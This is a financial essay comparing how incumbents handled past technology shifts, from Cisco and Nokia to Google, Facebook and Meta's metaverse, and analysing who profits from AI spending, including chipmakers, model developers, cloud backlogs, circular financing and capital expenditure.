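Nokia survived by concentrating on network equipment. At the end of 2025 its shares still cost about four-fifths less than at the end of 2007. The 2007 price was not extravagant, at about 14 times earnings.

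### Cisco and the internet

Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct data between computers. Its customers needed more of them as the internet spread, and revenue grew by more than 50% a year from 1995 to 2000, when it reached $18.9 billion. Cisco had few older products that the internet could make obsolete. It used its highly priced shares to buy other companies. In 1999 it agreed to pay about $6.9 billion in shares for Cerent, a maker of fibre-optic equipment with very few sales. Paying in overpriced shares saved Cisco's shareholders less than it seemed to, because companies such as Cerent were overpriced too.

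Cisco's share price peaked at $80.06 on March 27, 2000, according to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025). This was about 220 times the profit per share Cisco reported for the financial year ending that July, or about 150 times excluding acquisition costs. Parameter (2025) gives a forward P/E of 96.7 for late 1999, before the shares peaked. Cisco's market value fell from more than $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002, according to Fortune (2026).

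Investors had been right about the internet and mostly right about Cisco. Telephone companies and start-ups had bought too much equipment, and Cisco made a loss in 2001, but it kept well over half of the market for network switches for more than a decade. Its profit in 2005 was twice that of 2000. To give a buyer at the peak 9% a year, however, earnings would have had to grow much faster. If the P/E fell from 150 to 20 over ten years,

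Required earnings growth = 1.09 × (150/20)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 33% a year

Earnings per share on the same basis grew about 12% a year over the decade.

Cisco's shares passed their dot-com peak in December 2025, helped by demand for AI networking equipment (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*). Revenue grew 4.5% a year over the 25 financial years to July 2025. Reported earnings per share grew 8% a year over the same period, partly because buybacks reduced the number of shares. An investor who bought at the peak had received about $17 a share in dividends by the time the price recovered, for a total return of less than 1% a year.

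Even this overstates the recovery, because American consumer prices had risen about 90% since 2000. Without counting dividends, the buyer would have needed a share price of roughly $150 to recover the original purchasing power, but the record Fortune reported in May 2026 was $119.36.

### Google and the smartphone

In 2007, Google earned almost all its money from advertising on PCs. Phones threatened that business because the maker of a phone or its operating system could choose a different search engine. In 2005, Google had bought Android, a start-up with no product on sale, for a reported $50 million. It gave phone makers the software for free but required those that wanted its app store to install its search engine too. Almost four-fifths of the smartphones sold in 2013 ran Android.

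Google paid to be the default search engine on phones it did not control. Evidence at a US antitrust trial showed that it spent $26.3 billion on default placement on phones and browsers in 2021, about 18% of its search revenue, and that most of this went to Apple. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google had used such agreements to illegally maintain a monopoly. A later order banned exclusive agreements but allowed payments to continue. The European Commission had already fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 over its conditions for Android.

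Google's success on phones made its advertising less profitable at first. People clicked on more advertisements, but advertisers paid less for clicks on small screens, and the average price per click fell for several years from late 2011. Google's share price hardly changed between the end of 2007 and the end of 2012, because its P/E fell from 52 to 22 while its profit more than doubled. Most of the ten-year gain in the share price came in the second five years, after the P/E had fallen to a level that growth could support.

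### Facebook's move to phones

Facebook went public in May 2012 at $38 a share, just after warning investors that people were moving to its phone app, where it showed hardly any advertisements. The shares had fallen below $18 by September. Facebook began placing advertisements among friends' posts, a format that works well on a narrow screen. Phones accounted for 14% of its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2012 and 53% in the last quarter of 2013. The share price rose back above $38 in August 2013.

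Facebook's mobile product barely conflicted with its desktop one. Facebook had the same users and advertisers on both, and people looked at their phones more often than at their PCs. It also didn't need its own operating system to reach users, although Apple's later privacy rules showed the risk of depending on another company's.

Facebook bought two companies whose apps phone users might have chosen over its own. One was Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees and no revenue, which Facebook agreed to buy for $1 billion in April 2012. Court documents later showed that Instagram brought in $32 billion in revenue in 2021, more than a quarter of the parent company's total. Facebook's advertisers and sales system contributed to that figure, so Instagram might have earned less on its own.

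Facebook agreed to buy the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, and its direct financial return has been much weaker than Instagram's. WhatsApp's paid messages for businesses reached revenue of about $2 billion a year only in late 2025. The purchase may have been worth more as protection, because WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users and could have grown into a rival social network. American regulators argued that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. A judge rejected their case in November 2025, partly because TikTok and YouTube now compete for the same users' time.

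### The metaverse as a test of a growth story

Facebook bought Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, for about $2 billion in 2014. In October 2021 it changed its name to Meta and said virtual worlds would succeed the mobile internet. Meta is the clearest test among these cases of whether a growth story alone can support a share price, because the market for virtual worlds hardly existed and the company reported its virtual-reality division's results separately.

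The division, Reality Labs, lost $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* (2025). Its losses since late 2020 had passed $70 billion by then, according to AllMind AI's *Meta’s Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter*, and were close to $80 billion by the end of the year. Meta expected the division to lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025, which would have brought the total to about $94 billion by September 2026. The division's revenue from 2021 to 2025 was about $11 billion, much of it from headsets and smart glasses.

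Meta's share price fell from $382 in September 2021 to $89 in November 2022. Its profit for 2022 was $8.59 a share. At a discount rate of 9%, earning that profit every year for ever would be worth 8.59/0.09, or about $95 a share, so investors put a negative value on Meta's growth opportunities. Reality Labs' loss reduced that year's profit by about $4 a share after tax. Without that loss, flat profits would have been worth about $141 a share, so investors seem to have expected Meta either to keep wasting money or to earn less from advertising.

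Other problems pushed Meta's share price down too. Higher interest rates hurt most technology shares in 2022. Alphabet, which faced the same slowdown in advertising, fell 39% that year, while Meta fell 64%. The difference of 25 percentage points includes the effects of Apple's privacy rules and competition from TikTok as well as the metaverse. In October, after Meta forecast larger losses at Reality Labs, its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a single day, as they had in February. But the same forecast included a large rise in capital expenditure, which Meta said was mostly for AI. This was a month before ChatGPT appeared, and investors were unwilling to support spending on AI either.

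Meta's share price rose to 2.9 times its starting level in 2023. Earnings per share rose 73% as advertising recovered and the company cut jobs, and the P/E rose from 14 to about 24, which multiplied the price by another 1.7. Virtual reality contributed nothing to the recovery, and Reality Labs' losses grew from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion that year. In December 2025, Meta's shares rose about 3% in a day when news outlets reported that it planned to cut metaverse spending.

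The metaverse is therefore poor evidence that Meta could support its valuation with a story, and it also casts doubt on the idea that Meta invested to lift its share price. Managers who wanted mainly to please investors would have cut Reality Labs first, but Meta let the division's losses grow every year through 2025. Zuckerberg could keep funding it because he controls most of the votes, and his persistence suggests that he believed in the project. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* refers to a "scarring Reality Labs misallocation of capital" that left investors doubting the company's spending on AI.

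### Comparing the cases

Several of the winners were late. Microsoft followed Netscape in browsers and Amazon in the cloud, IBM set the standard for PCs four years after Apple launched the Apple II, and the first Android phone appeared more than a year after the iPhone. Nokia and Facebook moved early: Nokia had sold smartphones since the 1990s, and Facebook bought Oculus long before virtual reality had a large market. Bresnahan and colleagues explain that late entry can work only for a limited time, because users and developers are open to a new standard for a short period before most of them settle on one. Android arrived before that had happened in smartphones, but Windows Phone arrived afterwards and failed to win enough users and developers, even though Microsoft had far more money than most rivals.

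Shareholders gained most from a new technology when the same customers wanted the old and new products and the company could serve them without harming its existing reputation. Facebook's advertisers moved easily to phones, and Microsoft's business customers moved to Azure. IBM's PC and mainframe divisions shared many customers, but those customers wanted different things from the two machines. This fit is easier to judge afterwards. IBM's trusted name was a real advantage in the PC's first two years, and Nokia's factories and distribution looked like the right assets for selling smartphones.

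The best acquisitions were early and cheap. Google bought Android before it had a product, and Facebook bought Instagram before it had revenue. Large purchases made to catch up did badly. Besides Microsoft's loss on Nokia, Google paid $12.5 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2012 and sold the handset business two years later for $2.9 billion, although it kept most of the patents. This comparison makes early purchases look better than they were as a group, since hardly anyone remembers the small start-ups that Google and Facebook bought and closed.

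The price investors paid could matter more than the company's success. Cisco's shares rose 15% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 2005, but anyone who bought at the peak in March 2000 had lost nearly four-fifths of their money by then. Some investors did well despite paying a high P/E. Facebook's was about 88 when it listed, and its shares gained 31% a year through 2017 because earnings per share rose more than twelvefold. Facebook had yearly revenue of $3.7 billion when it listed, while Cisco had about five times as much in March 2000 and a much higher P/E. Nokia's shareholders paid only 14 times earnings, but they did worse over the following decade than Cisco's did after March 2000 because most of Nokia's profit disappeared.

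## Who is earning the money from AI so far?

Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI companies, has made the largest profits from AI so far. The best-known model developers lose money or roughly break even. Suppliers also did well after the rise of the PC, when Microsoft and Intel, which both supplied IBM, ended up worth more than IBM.

### Following a customer's payment

Suppose a law firm subscribes to a program that checks contracts. The program's maker pays a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for each token the developer's model reads or writes. The developer rents computing power from a cloud provider, which buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, develops the Gemini models and sells applications that use them.

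The table gives results for the quarter to September 2026, or to late October for Nvidia.

| Layer | Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted operating) | −$1.09 |
| Models | Anthropic | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn (operating) | −$0.03 |
| Cloud | Google Cloud | $30.7bn | $11.1bn (operating) | $0.36 |
| Chips | Nvidia | $115.8bn | $65.3bn (net) | $0.56 |

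The profit measures differ. Nvidia's is after tax, and OpenAI's leaves out some costs, so on equal terms the gap would be wider still.

Application companies are missing from the table because there are thousands of them and few publish profits. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent about $19 billion on AI applications in 2025. Competition is intense because newcomers can rent a strong model instead of building one, and because some suppliers are also rivals. Cursor, a popular program for writing code, rents models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell their own coding tools.

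Model developers' revenue has grown extremely fast. OpenAI's more than tripled in 2025, to $13.07 billion (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

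The two revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Investors who tried to correct for this estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, when the company's own figure was close to $50 billion. The same correction would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

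Some reported losses are much larger than those in the table. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Notes convertible into Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost to Anthropic. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, while TechSpot gives $21 billion. Zitron also reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion, which is $21 billion more than its revenue, so the rest of the larger loss probably came from outside its operations.

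AI developers are already competing on price. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The cloud companies are under less pressure to cut prices because computing power is scarce. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which costs considerably more than capacity under a long contract.

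Nvidia faces the least competition. It kept almost 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It expects that margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The same report puts data-centre sales to the largest cloud and internet companies at $60.1 billion, which implies growth of about 70% in a year. Data-centre sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion. Sales to the largest companies may have grown more slowly because those companies use more chips of their own, or because they rent some capacity from the smaller clouds.

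Customers' payments for AI are still far below these chip sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion, a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. The large technology companies also earn money from AI, but they buy many of the chips with profits from older businesses or borrowed money, and expect to recover the cost over several years. Nvidia is paid when a data centre is built, before customers start using it, so it profits from a building boom whether or not the data centres later pay for themselves.

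### The incumbents' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

An incumbent whose own AI products disappoint can still gain from an entrant's success if it owns part of the entrant. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI has since sold shares to other investors, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now. Under terms the companies revised in April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, but that right is no longer exclusive.

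Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, Amazon's stake about $255 billion and Google's about $240 billion.

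Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Its paper gain is about five times the operating profit of its cloud business in 2025. Amazon's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 already included $16.8 billion of that gain before tax, according to Fortune (2026). Like Alphabet's loss on SpaceX, such gains affect net profit but not operating profit, and a fall in Anthropic's shares would reverse them.

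These stakes bring little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares held mainly by its business partners are non-voting, while a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The stakes are also only a partial hedge. If Anthropic took $1 of value from Google's own AI business, Google would recover about 14 cents through its stake in Anthropic.

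### The circularity objection

Critics object that some of this success is circular, since the cloud companies are partly paying their own customers. The argument has four steps:

1. A cloud company buys shares in a model developer.
2. The developer spends the money renting computers from the same cloud company.
3. The cloud company reports the rent as revenue, which makes its growth look stronger.
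4. The growth encourages investors to value both companies more highly, so the cloud company also reports a gain on its shares and builds more data centres.

Suppose a developer receives $6 billion from customers in a year, $4 billion from outside investors and $10 billion from a cloud company. It spends $15 billion on that company's cloud services and $5 billion on staff and other costs. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what it could spend on cloud services if some of the money stopped coming in.

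| Situation | Customers | Outside investors | Cloud company | Other costs | Left for the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All funding continues | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Cloud company stops investing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside investors stop too | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Customers pay more and nobody invests | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The whole $15 billion counts as revenue under accounting rules because the cloud company supplied the computing. But $10 billion of it depends on the cloud company's own investment and another $4 billion on outside investors. If the computing costs $9 billion to supply, the cloud company reports an operating profit of $6 billion, even though it has received $15 billion in cash and paid out $19 billion, including $10 billion for the shares. If it stops investing, its revenue falls to $5 billion, but most of the $9 billion cost remains because the data centres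 already exist.

In the last row, customer payments have grown enough to cover all the costs, and the circularity has disappeared. Anthropic is close to this point. Its computing costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue covered 97% of all its operating costs. OpenAI's revenue covered a little under half of its costs, so its spending still depends heavily on investors.

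The cloud companies' investments are also smaller than the contracts that came with them. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI before the restructuring, which is 5% of the $250 billion that OpenAI then agreed to spend on Azure. Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic is 16% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion if Anthropic meets certain milestones, according to Catenaa. That would be a third of Anthropic's minimum spending on Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, equal to 36% of OpenAI's contracts with Amazon.

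Most of the promised spending will therefore have to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Money from public shareholders isn't circular, but it can stop. The second and third rows of the table show how much that could hurt a cloud company whose customer still loses money.

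Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, provides more direct seller financing. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips, according to contracts described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $10 billion of rent would grow to a debt of about $15.6 billion after five years.

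Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars to its customers in the late 1990s and lost much of the money when many of them failed. A lender like Lucent or Broadcom can at best get its money back with interest. A shareholder can also lose its whole investment, but it shares in any gains, as Amazon has.

### Dependence on two customers

A cloud company's backlog is the future revenue that customers have contracted to pay. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. It counts contracts at face value, including amounts that customers may never use. Anthropic disclosed a larger total of $895 billion for computing and infrastructure.

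| Cloud company | Backlog | Owed by OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $625bn | about $280bn (OpenAI only) | 45% |
| Amazon, September 2026 | $578bn | up to $248bn | up to 43% |
| Oracle, September 2026 | $664bn | up to $300bn (OpenAI only) | up to 45% |

Microsoft published its own percentage. The percentages for Amazon and Oracle are AIStockWire's contract values divided by each company's backlog. Amazon's backlog comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Oracle's from Moadel (2026), *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*. These two percentages are upper limits because the developers have already spent some of the contract money, which is no longer in the backlog. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, $121.3 billion, equals about a quarter of the cloud backlog of more than $460 billion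 that Alphabet reported for March 2026.

Microsoft's Amy Hood replied in January 2026 that the other 55% of the company's backlog came from a wide range of customers and had grown 28% in a year. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts in December 2025 that the company could move unused capacity to another customer within hours. That would help if one developer failed while demand for AI stayed strong, but much less if demand fell, since other customers would want less capacity too.

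The contracts give the cloud companies some protection. Sean reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing. OpenAI is harder to judge because it has made no public filing, and AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of its contracts.

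Investors already treat the suppliers as dependent on OpenAI. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 6% and Nvidia 3% during the day on October 8, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion, not $70 billion. Investors had learned more about how OpenAI counted its sales, but the sales had not changed. Outsiders also have trouble tracing the connections. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named only four of them in their 2026 filings.

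### Does distribution win customers?

The incumbents can offer AI to billions of people through Office, Google Search, Android and Instagram. This has worked best for Google, whose Gemini app passed a billion monthly users. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, so ChatGPT probably still had more regular users. Google also won a contract in January 2026 to supply the model behind Apple's Siri, which suggests it competes on quality as well as distribution.

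Microsoft's results are weaker. In January 2026, only about 3% of business users of Microsoft 365 had a paid Copilot seat, even though Copilot is built into programs they use every day. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is newer. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in its first month and a half. That is a fast start, but the number doesn't show how many people kept using Muse or would pay for it.

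The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue. Claude has far fewer consumers than ChatGPT or Gemini, but Anthropic earns more than OpenAI because businesses use its models heavily. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI now also makes most of its sales to businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In August, OpenAI's advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, about 0.4% of what Google Search earns at its current rate.

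In the business market, the incumbents earn money by distributing their rivals' products. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The cloud companies bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest. This is consistent with Teece's theory of complementary assets, in which companies that control distribution can profit from other companies' inventions, though the fees are modest if the developer keeps most of each sale.

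### Making their own chips

Every large cloud company wants to keep some of the profit that now goes to Nvidia. At Nvidia's current margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If a cloud company could get an equally good chip of its own for $50, including design costs and its partners' fees, it would pay half as much per chip.

Google is furthest ahead in making its own AI chips. According to Sean, Anthropic expects to use $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, on top of its minimum contract. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with its own Trainium chips. Microsoft and Meta started later and rely more on Nvidia. Switching away from Nvidia takes work because many developers have written their software for its chips. Some of the savings from in-house chips also go to partners such as Broadcom. So far, in-house chips have not stopped Nvidia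 from doubling its revenue in a year.

### Cheap models and independent agents

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The Record reported in November 2026 on a study by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work, which would protect American developers in that part of the market.

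Cheap models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic most directly, since customers can use them for simpler tasks and pay for the best models only when necessary. Application companies gain from lower costs. Cloud companies could gain or lose. They can rent out computers to run any model, but if a task needs a tenth as much computing, customers have to run ten times as many tasks to keep demand the same. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would also lose on their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic if those two had to cut prices sharply.

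AI agents that carry out tasks for users could also weaken Google, Meta and Amazon by reducing the number of advertisements people see. A person who searches for a hotel may click on three advertisements before booking. An agent can compare the same hotels without looking at any advertisements, and the user may never open the search engine or the travel app. The incumbents can offer their own agents, as Meta does with Muse, and try to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. Cloud businesses should benefit from agents, which use far more computing than a short conversation with a chatbot.

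### The court rulings on Google and Meta

American courts have limited how Google can use its distribution but have left it largely intact. In the search monopoly case, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He banned exclusive agreements, including those for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He later limited default-placement contracts to one year. Rivals such as OpenAI can therefore bid every year for the default placements Google pays for, although few could match Google's spending.

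Mehta gave competition from AI chatbots as a reason for restraint, so the rise of ChatGPT helped Google in court even as it threatened Google's business. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In a separate case, a judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for software that places advertisements on other companies' websites. That ruling affects a business that is smaller than search and growing more slowly.

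Meta won its case over Instagram and WhatsApp, and the government appealed. The ruling lets Meta keep apps it can use to distribute AI. But the judge pointed to competition from TikTok and YouTube, which suggests that Meta's position is less secure than its size implies, since people could just as easily spend their time on those apps or with a chatbot.

### The fall in software shares

Other established software companies had a much worse start to 2026. At the end of January, Anthropic released additions to its Cowork agent for tasks in law, finance and sales. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell about 20%. Investors also sold shares in Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow. A widely held fund of American software shares was soon about 30% below its peak from the previous autumn.

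These companies' revenue was still growing, by about 10% a year at Salesforce and more than 20% at ServiceNow. Investors feared that AI agents would let customers employ fewer people and so buy fewer subscriptions, or that customers would use AI to write their own software. Microsoft's Office business faces the same risk, but Microsoft also rents computers to agent developers and owns part of OpenAI. Salesforce and Adobe have no comparable cloud business to make up for lost subscriptions.

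A falling share price doesn't prove that customers will leave. By September 2026, analysts cited in 中财网's *AI基建万亿美元订单托底 云厂商分化加剧* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, thought companies' technology budgets were returning to ServiceNow, the data company Snowflake and the security company CrowdStrike. Customers keep important records and run daily operations on these companies' systems, and an AI agent may need access to those systems to do its work. The vendors most at risk are probably those whose product is mainly a convenient way to do a task that an agent can now do directly.

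## Can the spending on AI pay for itself?

Chipmakers get paid while data centres are being built, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have to earn back what they spend over the following years, from cloud customers and from older businesses that AI improves or protects. The four companies expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

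### Spending and cash since 2022

The yearly figures below come from the companies' accounts, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's years end in June.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, capital expenditure | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 39.4 |
| Microsoft, free cash flow | 65.1 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 71.6 | positive |
| Alphabet, capital expenditure | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
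| Alphabet, free cash flow | 60.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | −9.1 |
| Meta, capital expenditure | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 34.9 |
| Meta, free cash flow | 18.4 | 43.0 | 52.1 | 43.6 | −2.1 |
| Amazon, capital expenditure | 58.3 | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 | 75.9 |
| Amazon, free cash flow | −11.6 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 11.2 | about −33.5 |

The four companies spent more in one quarter of 2026 than in all of 2022. Amazon reports free cash flow as twelve-month totals, so its last figure is an estimate from those totals. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and Amazon (2026) attributes the change mainly to investment in AI.

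Alphabet's underlying position is better than its third-quarter free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion suggests. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that tax payments, unpaid customer bills, unsold stock and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. If they had added the same amount this year, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. But over nine months, capital expenditure doubled to $132 billion while cash from operations rose only 13%, to $127 billion. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its 2026 spending forecast.

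Depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, has grown more slowly than spending.

| Depreciation and similar charges, $bn | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14.5 | 13.9 | 22.3 | 34.2 |
| Alphabet | 13.5 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Meta | 8.7 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Amazon | 41.9 | 48.7 | 52.8 | 65.8 |

(Amazon's figures also cover video content and some leases, and Microsoft's include charges for businesses it has bought.)

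Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its capital expenditure. Most of this year's capital expenditure will therefore reduce its reported profit in later years, even if Alphabet stops expanding now.

### Leases and spending on other things

The $720 billion to $740 billion total combines figures that the companies calculate differently. Microsoft includes finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat like purchases paid for in instalments. In the September quarter it reported capital expenditure of $45.2 billion, with finance leases of $7.4 billion and cash purchases of $39.4 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The two parts add up to more than the total because Microsoft pays for some equipment after it arrives. For finance leases, Meta includes only its repayments. The forecasts from Alphabet and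 Amazon are for cash purchases.

Leasing also makes Microsoft's free cash flow look higher, because the measure leaves out assets acquired through finance leases. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the 2025 financial year was $88 billion with those leases and $65 billion without them. Subtracting the difference would cut that year's free cash flow from $72 billion to about $48 billion, which is still a large surplus. Microsoft has since reduced the share it leases, and it was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the latest quarter.

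These totals leave out some computing costs, such as rented capacity, which is a running cost. Alphabet told investors in July that it was renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it did not have enough of its own, according to S&P Global (2026).

Part of the money has little to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. At all four companies, new servers also run ordinary databases, videos and advertising systems. None of the companies publishes how much of its spending goes to AI, partly because the same machine can do both kinds of work.

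### The turn to borrowing

A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow, or sell shares or other assets. Reported profit doesn't help until it arrives as cash. Amazon's net profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its Anthropic shares (Amazon (2026)). Amazon can't pay builders with that gain unless it sells some of the shares or borrows against them.

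After years of buying back its shares, Alphabet bought back none in the third quarter and raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. Gerut reports that in June it had announced a share sale of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Selling shares avoids interest payments and a fixed repayment date, but existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of whatever the data centres earn.

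Meta has also moved some financing outside its own accounts. In October 2025 it set up a $27 billion joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta rents the buildings. Meta can leave after the first four years, but it has guaranteed the investors a minimum value for the site, so it keeps much of the risk.

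Borrowing to invest in AI magnifies shareholders' percentage gains and losses without making the investment more productive. Suppose a company buys $100 of equipment and borrows half the money at 5% interest. If the equipment returns 9% a year, shareholders earn $6.50 on their $50 after interest, or 13%. If it returns 2%, they lose 1%, whereas without debt they would have gained 2%.

Debt can also outlast the equipment it pays for. A company that sells a 20-year bond to buy chips that last six years will have to repay most of the debt from later projects or other businesses. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have other businesses large enough to repay it, but a smaller data-centre company may not.

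### What the assets would have to earn

If investors require 9% a year, a constant payment A that lasts for ever is worth A/0.09 today. A payment that stops after n years is worth less, because the investor loses an endless series that would have started after year n. Subtracting the value of the lost part gives

Value today = A/r × [1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the cost K and solving for A gives the yearly amount that repays the cost and provides the required return:

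A = rK / [1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ]

If K = $730 billion, r = 9% and n = 6, the bracket is 1 − 1/1.677 = 0.404, so A is $65.7 billion / 0.404, or about $163 billion. If n = 4 instead, the bracket is 0.292 and A is about $225 billion. The assets must earn these amounts before tax but after power, staff and other running costs.

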